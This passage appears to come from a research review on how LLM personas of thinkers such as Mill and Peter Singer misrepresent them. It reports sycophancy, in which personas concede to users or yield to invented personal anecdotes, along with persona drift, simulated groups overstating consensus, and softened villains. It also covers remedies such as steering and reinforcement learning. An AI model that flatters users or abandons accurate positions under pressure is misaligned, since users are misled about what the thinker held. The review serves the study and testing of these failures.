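Each test was a single exchange, and the researchers expect longer conversations to produce larger shifts. The scale applies only to US politics, and a paragraph about a group of voters gives a model much less to base a persona on than a philosopher's works do. The scores show the general direction of the shifts but are too imprecise to rank similar models with confidence. When three people rated 100 of the comments, their average ratings had a correlation of 0.63 with the judges' scores.

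### Courteous and combative personas

The temperament in a persona's description affects how readily the model agrees with users. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) created 275 personas, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and had 13 small open models play them. They scored each character's agreeableness by having the model rate how well 40 statements about trust, altruism, cooperation and sympathy described the character. The model then replied in character to 4,950 prompts in which a user stated an opinion and asked for agreement.

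In nine of the 13 models, more agreeable personas agreed with users more often, with correlations from 0.22 to 0.87. The largest difference between the more agreeable half of the personas and the less agreeable half was 1.28 standard deviations. But in the same nine models, the personas on average agreed with users less than the model did without a persona. On a scale where 1 means agreeing every time, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.36 without a persona and averaged 0.05 with one.

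Shah and colleagues' result seems to conflict with the political study, where having a persona hardly mattered, possibly because they counted how often a persona agreed rather than how far its answer changed when the user's opinion changed. A confrontational critic may reject nearly everything, including opinions the character ought to share, so some low scores may reflect false objections. The software also classified replies by matching keywords and patterns, which may miss polite disagreement.

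Developers should therefore be careful with the adjectives they use to describe a persona. Describing Mill as courteous and open-minded would be fair, but it might produce a persona that concedes too much, while "combative" might produce one that argues with users who are right about him. A developer can test for these effects by asking the same questions with each description.

### Long conversations

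Most persona tests stop after one answer, but a student might talk to a Mill persona for an hour. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, ran conversations of more than 100 rounds with seven models and eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The user either interviewed the character about its life and opinions or asked for practical help, such as a shortbread recipe. The researchers gave the models the same test questions at ten points, from before the first round to after the last.

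The personas faded in both kinds of conversation, and faster when the user wanted practical help. The models went back to behaving like the plain assistant rather than becoming erratic, and their scores on a personality test moved from the character's toward the assistant's. By the end, the number of word patterns that distinguished the persona's answers from the assistant's had fallen by 41 percent. Larger models also drifted, but less. The conversations all fitted within the models' limits on text length, so the models hadn't lost the instructions. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that a short description of a persona has less influence as the rest of the conversation grows.

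These users weren't trying to change the character's mind, so the decay is separate from sycophancy, although the two can look the same. If a Mill persona defends the death penalty in the first round and opposes it in the eightieth, the user's pressure may have changed its answer, or the model may have reverted to the assistant's own opinion. To find out which, a tester can hold an equally long conversation about neutral subjects and then ask the same question. Few real users would see the full decline, since the test conversations were longer than 99.99 percent of those in WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations.

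Kelley and Riedl applied pressure over a longer conversation. They had one copy of Qwen3 235B defend an assigned position, such as the claim that biofuel is a sustainable way to cut carbon emissions, while another copy argued against it for ten rounds. The defender's instructions allowed it to reconsider in response to a counterargument. It abandoned its position significantly more often when the challenger used invented personal experiences than when the challenges were generic.

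When models gave personal advice, information about the user instead made them more likely to question how the user had framed the problem. A Mill persona that debates with users is closer to the first case than to personal advice. Some changes of position might still be faithful to Mill, because personal experience can be evidence and he might have given it some weight. A tester could compare how the persona responds when a user reports a relevant experience and when a user reports an equally vivid but irrelevant one.

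### Simulated people who agree too often

Personas can also influence each other. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, compared 100 real groups with simulations of them. The real groups had discussed the Wason task, a logic puzzle about which of four cards one must turn over to check a rule. Each simulated member started with the answer one real participant had chosen before the discussion. Shao mainly used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in an ordinary chat mode and in a mode that reasons before it answers.

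The simulated groups reached full agreement far too often. The fairest comparison covers the 45 groups in which every human participant spoke. Everyone ended with the same answer in 51.1 percent of the human groups, 85.2 percent of the chat-mode groups and 95.6 percent of the reasoning-mode groups. Across all 100 groups, those simulated with a second model, Qwen3-14B, reached full agreement 65.7 percent of the time, compared with 24.0 percent for the human groups. The human figure is low partly because about a fifth of participants never posted, and the records kept their last recorded choice.

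A control experiment helps separate the other members' influence from the model's own opinion. When Shao hid the members' messages from one another, full agreement in chat mode fell from 87 percent to 31 percent, so most of the agreement in that mode depended on the discussion. In reasoning mode, agreement was 91 percent even with the messages hidden, and always on the correct answer. These simulated people had mostly dropped the beliefs they were supposed to hold and solved the puzzle. A Mill persona built on a strong reasoning model could likewise work out its own answer to a question about trade or punishment and present it as Mill's.

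Agreement was also a poor sign of accuracy. After Shao replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with words such as "maple" and "candle", the reasoning-mode groups still agreed 98.7 percent of the time, but 74 percent of all the groups agreed on a wrong answer. So if several copies of a Mill persona discuss a question and reach the same conclusion, their agreement is weak evidence of what Mill thought.

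The puzzle has a correct answer, and personas may behave differently on matters of opinion. Shao also simulated a Japanese classroom discussion about the ethics of using AI in hiring, in which the simulated people held their opinions more stubbornly than the real ones did. This result is very tentative because it comes from only five groups and 20 people, but it is a reason to test a persona for stubbornness as well as for giving way.

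### The Peter Singer chatbot

The closest evidence on a named thinker is an interview with a chatbot of Peter Singer, a living utilitarian philosopher known for his work on the treatment of animals. Häyry, who knows Singer personally, asked it whether scientists should reconsider using *C. elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long, in research if the worm meets some of the criteria for sentience.

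The chatbot first defended the research, arguing that the harm to the worms was negligible and the possible benefits were huge. Häyry then argued that, as a precaution, scientists should stop exposing the worms to smells they try to avoid unless it is certain that the worms feel nothing. The chatbot gradually warmed to this idea, but the real Singer didn't. He said that it would be odd to ban bad smells for worms when flatulence in public is legal, and that science can't progress without trade-offs.

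Häyry found the chatbot's answers close to what he would expect from Singer, except that it tended to avoid confrontation at some crucial points. Singer shared this impression, although he wrote that there is "nothing it gets really wrong". In *Is that what I think like?*, Ghose, who made the chatbot, explains that he chose this tone and designed the persona to "aim to provide excellent, friendly and efficient replies at all times". He regards the chatbot as a portrait of Singer's public persona, made to welcome anyone who wants to discuss Singer's ideas, and doubts that it should match how Singer argues in private.

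One interview can show that a chatbot built from a philosopher's writings, with his cooperation, may accept an argument he rejects, but not how often this happens or why. Häyry gave a reason, so the chatbot may have been responding to his argument rather than his opinion. The instructions to be friendly may also have made it more accommodating, regardless of any habit left by the model's training. Häyry also raises the possibility that Singer's published work supports more precaution than he now accepts. If so, the chatbot represented his writings accurately but not his current view.

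A controlled version of the interview could distinguish these explanations. One user would favour precaution without giving a reason, another would give Häyry's argument, and a third would argue for continuing the research. The tester would repeat all three conversations without the instruction to be friendly, and Singer could say which replies he accepts. The tester could also use the chatbot's existing conversations. Ghose reports more than 80,000 messages since September 2024, with users in 100 countries.

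### Errors that don't come from the user

A persona can also misrepresent a thinker in the same way to everyone. In *On Liberty*, Mill says that despotism is a legitimate way to govern "barbarians", provided the aim is to improve them. If a persona omits or softens this for every user, its user-induced shift is 0, but it still misrepresents Mill.

Models seem to tone down immoral characters. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had models act out scenes as 800 characters, 200 at each of four moral levels, from paragons such as Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables* to villains such as Joffrey Baratheon, the cruel young king in *Game of Thrones*. Each score started at 5, and the researchers deducted points for behaviour that a judge model found inconsistent with the character and added a small bonus for longer parts. The average was 3.21 for paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good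 characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The largest drop was between flawed but good characters and egoists, who are selfish but not malicious. The models had most trouble with deceit and manipulation, which they often replaced with crude aggression.

Yi and colleagues suspect that safety training, which teaches models to avoid harmful output, makes them worse at playing villains. This would explain why models with more safety training did particularly badly in those roles. But the experiment didn't isolate the cause, and a subtle liar may just be harder to write than a kind man. A firmer test would compare the same model before and after safety training. The characters were also fictional, and Mill was not a villain, so the study gives only indirect support to the worry that a model playing Mill will soften his harsher views.

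How far a persona shifts a model's answers also depends on the model. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) gave 15 models 100 personas and a standard questionnaire about morality, and repeated each of its 30 questions ten times. Personas changed the answers in every model. On a scale from 0 to 5, a question's average rating typically had a standard deviation across personas of 0.66 to 1.04 points, depending on the model.

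The models differed far more in how steady a persona's answers were from one repetition to the next. The steadiest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was about 33 times as steady as the least steady, and model family accounted for 96 percent of the variation on a logarithmic scale. Costa and colleagues didn't have users express opinions, so their results don't show which models resist pressure. The following comparisons can help a tester find the source of an error.

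| Comparison | Result | Likely source of the error |
|---|---|---|
| The persona with users who hold opposite opinions | The answer follows the user | The user's pull |
| The persona and the plain assistant, with a neutral user | Both give the same answer, and it isn't Mill's | The model's own opinion |
| The persona at the start and after a long neutral conversation | Only the first answer is Mill's | Decay of the persona |
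| Mill's offensive views and his merely unfashionable ones | The persona misstates only the offensive ones | Softening, perhaps from safety training |

Mill's opposition to the secret ballot would suit the last comparison, because few people share it today but hardly anyone finds it offensive. Some errors will have more than one source. For example, a persona might soften Mill's view of "barbarians" for a neutral user and drop it for a user who objects.

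### Remedies

Researchers have made models agree less and stay in their roles more consistently, but they have not yet done this with personas of historical thinkers. The easiest remedy to try is to tell the model explicitly to keep its role. In Shao's simulated groups, this reduced full agreement from 98.7 to 81.7 percent in chat mode and from 100 to 96 percent in reasoning mode. Reminding each member of its original belief on every turn didn't help further. For long conversations, Luz de Araujo and colleagues propose showing the model only the earlier exchanges relevant to the current question, but they haven't tested this.

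Another method, called steering, changes a model's internal activity while it answers. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, tried it on 300 philosophy questions for which the user had already stated an opinion. They used published measurements of how a model's activity differs between its normal state and a role such as sceptic, judge or devil's advocate, and added that difference at one point inside the model:

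h′ = h + α·v

Here h is the list of numbers that represents the text at that point, v is the direction associated with the role, and α sets the strength. Without steering, Gemma 2 27B chose the user's answer 59.7 percent of the time and Qwen 3 32B 84 percent. The sceptic direction lowered Gemma's rate by 9.6 percentage points, and a direction made specifically to reduce sycophancy lowered it by 8.9.

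The three critical roles worked about as well as the special direction on Qwen too. But random directions also reduced Qwen's agreement, so part of the effect may come from disturbing the model in any way. With the sceptic or judge direction, Qwen still answered correctly about all 16 true and false factual claims. This suggests that steering hadn't made it object to everything, but it doesn't show whether a steered Mill persona would still agree with a user who is right about Mill.

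Steering can also change a model's tone without changing its choice. In one test, the user wrote as John Locke, the seventeenth-century philosopher who held that knowledge comes from experience. Gemma normally called it an honour to talk to him and took his side. When steered in the sceptic direction, it wrote "I must respectfully disagree" but still chose the same one of the two set answers. Kelkar and colleagues acknowledge that the example shows only a change in phrasing. A judge relying on such phrases would overstate how much a persona disagrees.

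Training can make a persona more consistent. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to correct simulated patients who recovered from depression after a few turns with a therapist, and simulated students whom a teacher could easily talk into a different learning style. Both failures resemble a persona giving way to a user. A judge model compared each reply with the persona's description, and the consistency score was

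C = (1/T) · Σ J(P, rₜ)

where P is the description, rₜ is the reply in round t, T is the number of replies, and J is 1 if the reply fits the description and 0 if it doesn't. The researchers then rewarded Llama 3.1 8B for consistent replies. Its score rose by 58.5 percent as a chat partner, 20.6 percent as a student and 37.6 percent as a patient, and it stayed high in longer conversations.

Model judges provided both the reward and the final score, so some of the gain may reflect replies that suit the judge, but human ratings of ten conversations also supported the improvement. Abdulhai and colleagues also warn that their method may penalize justified changes of mind. If the description of Mill says only that he supported the death penalty, the training would discourage the persona from taking Gilpin's figures on acquittals seriously. The description should therefore include what Mill said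 would make him reconsider.
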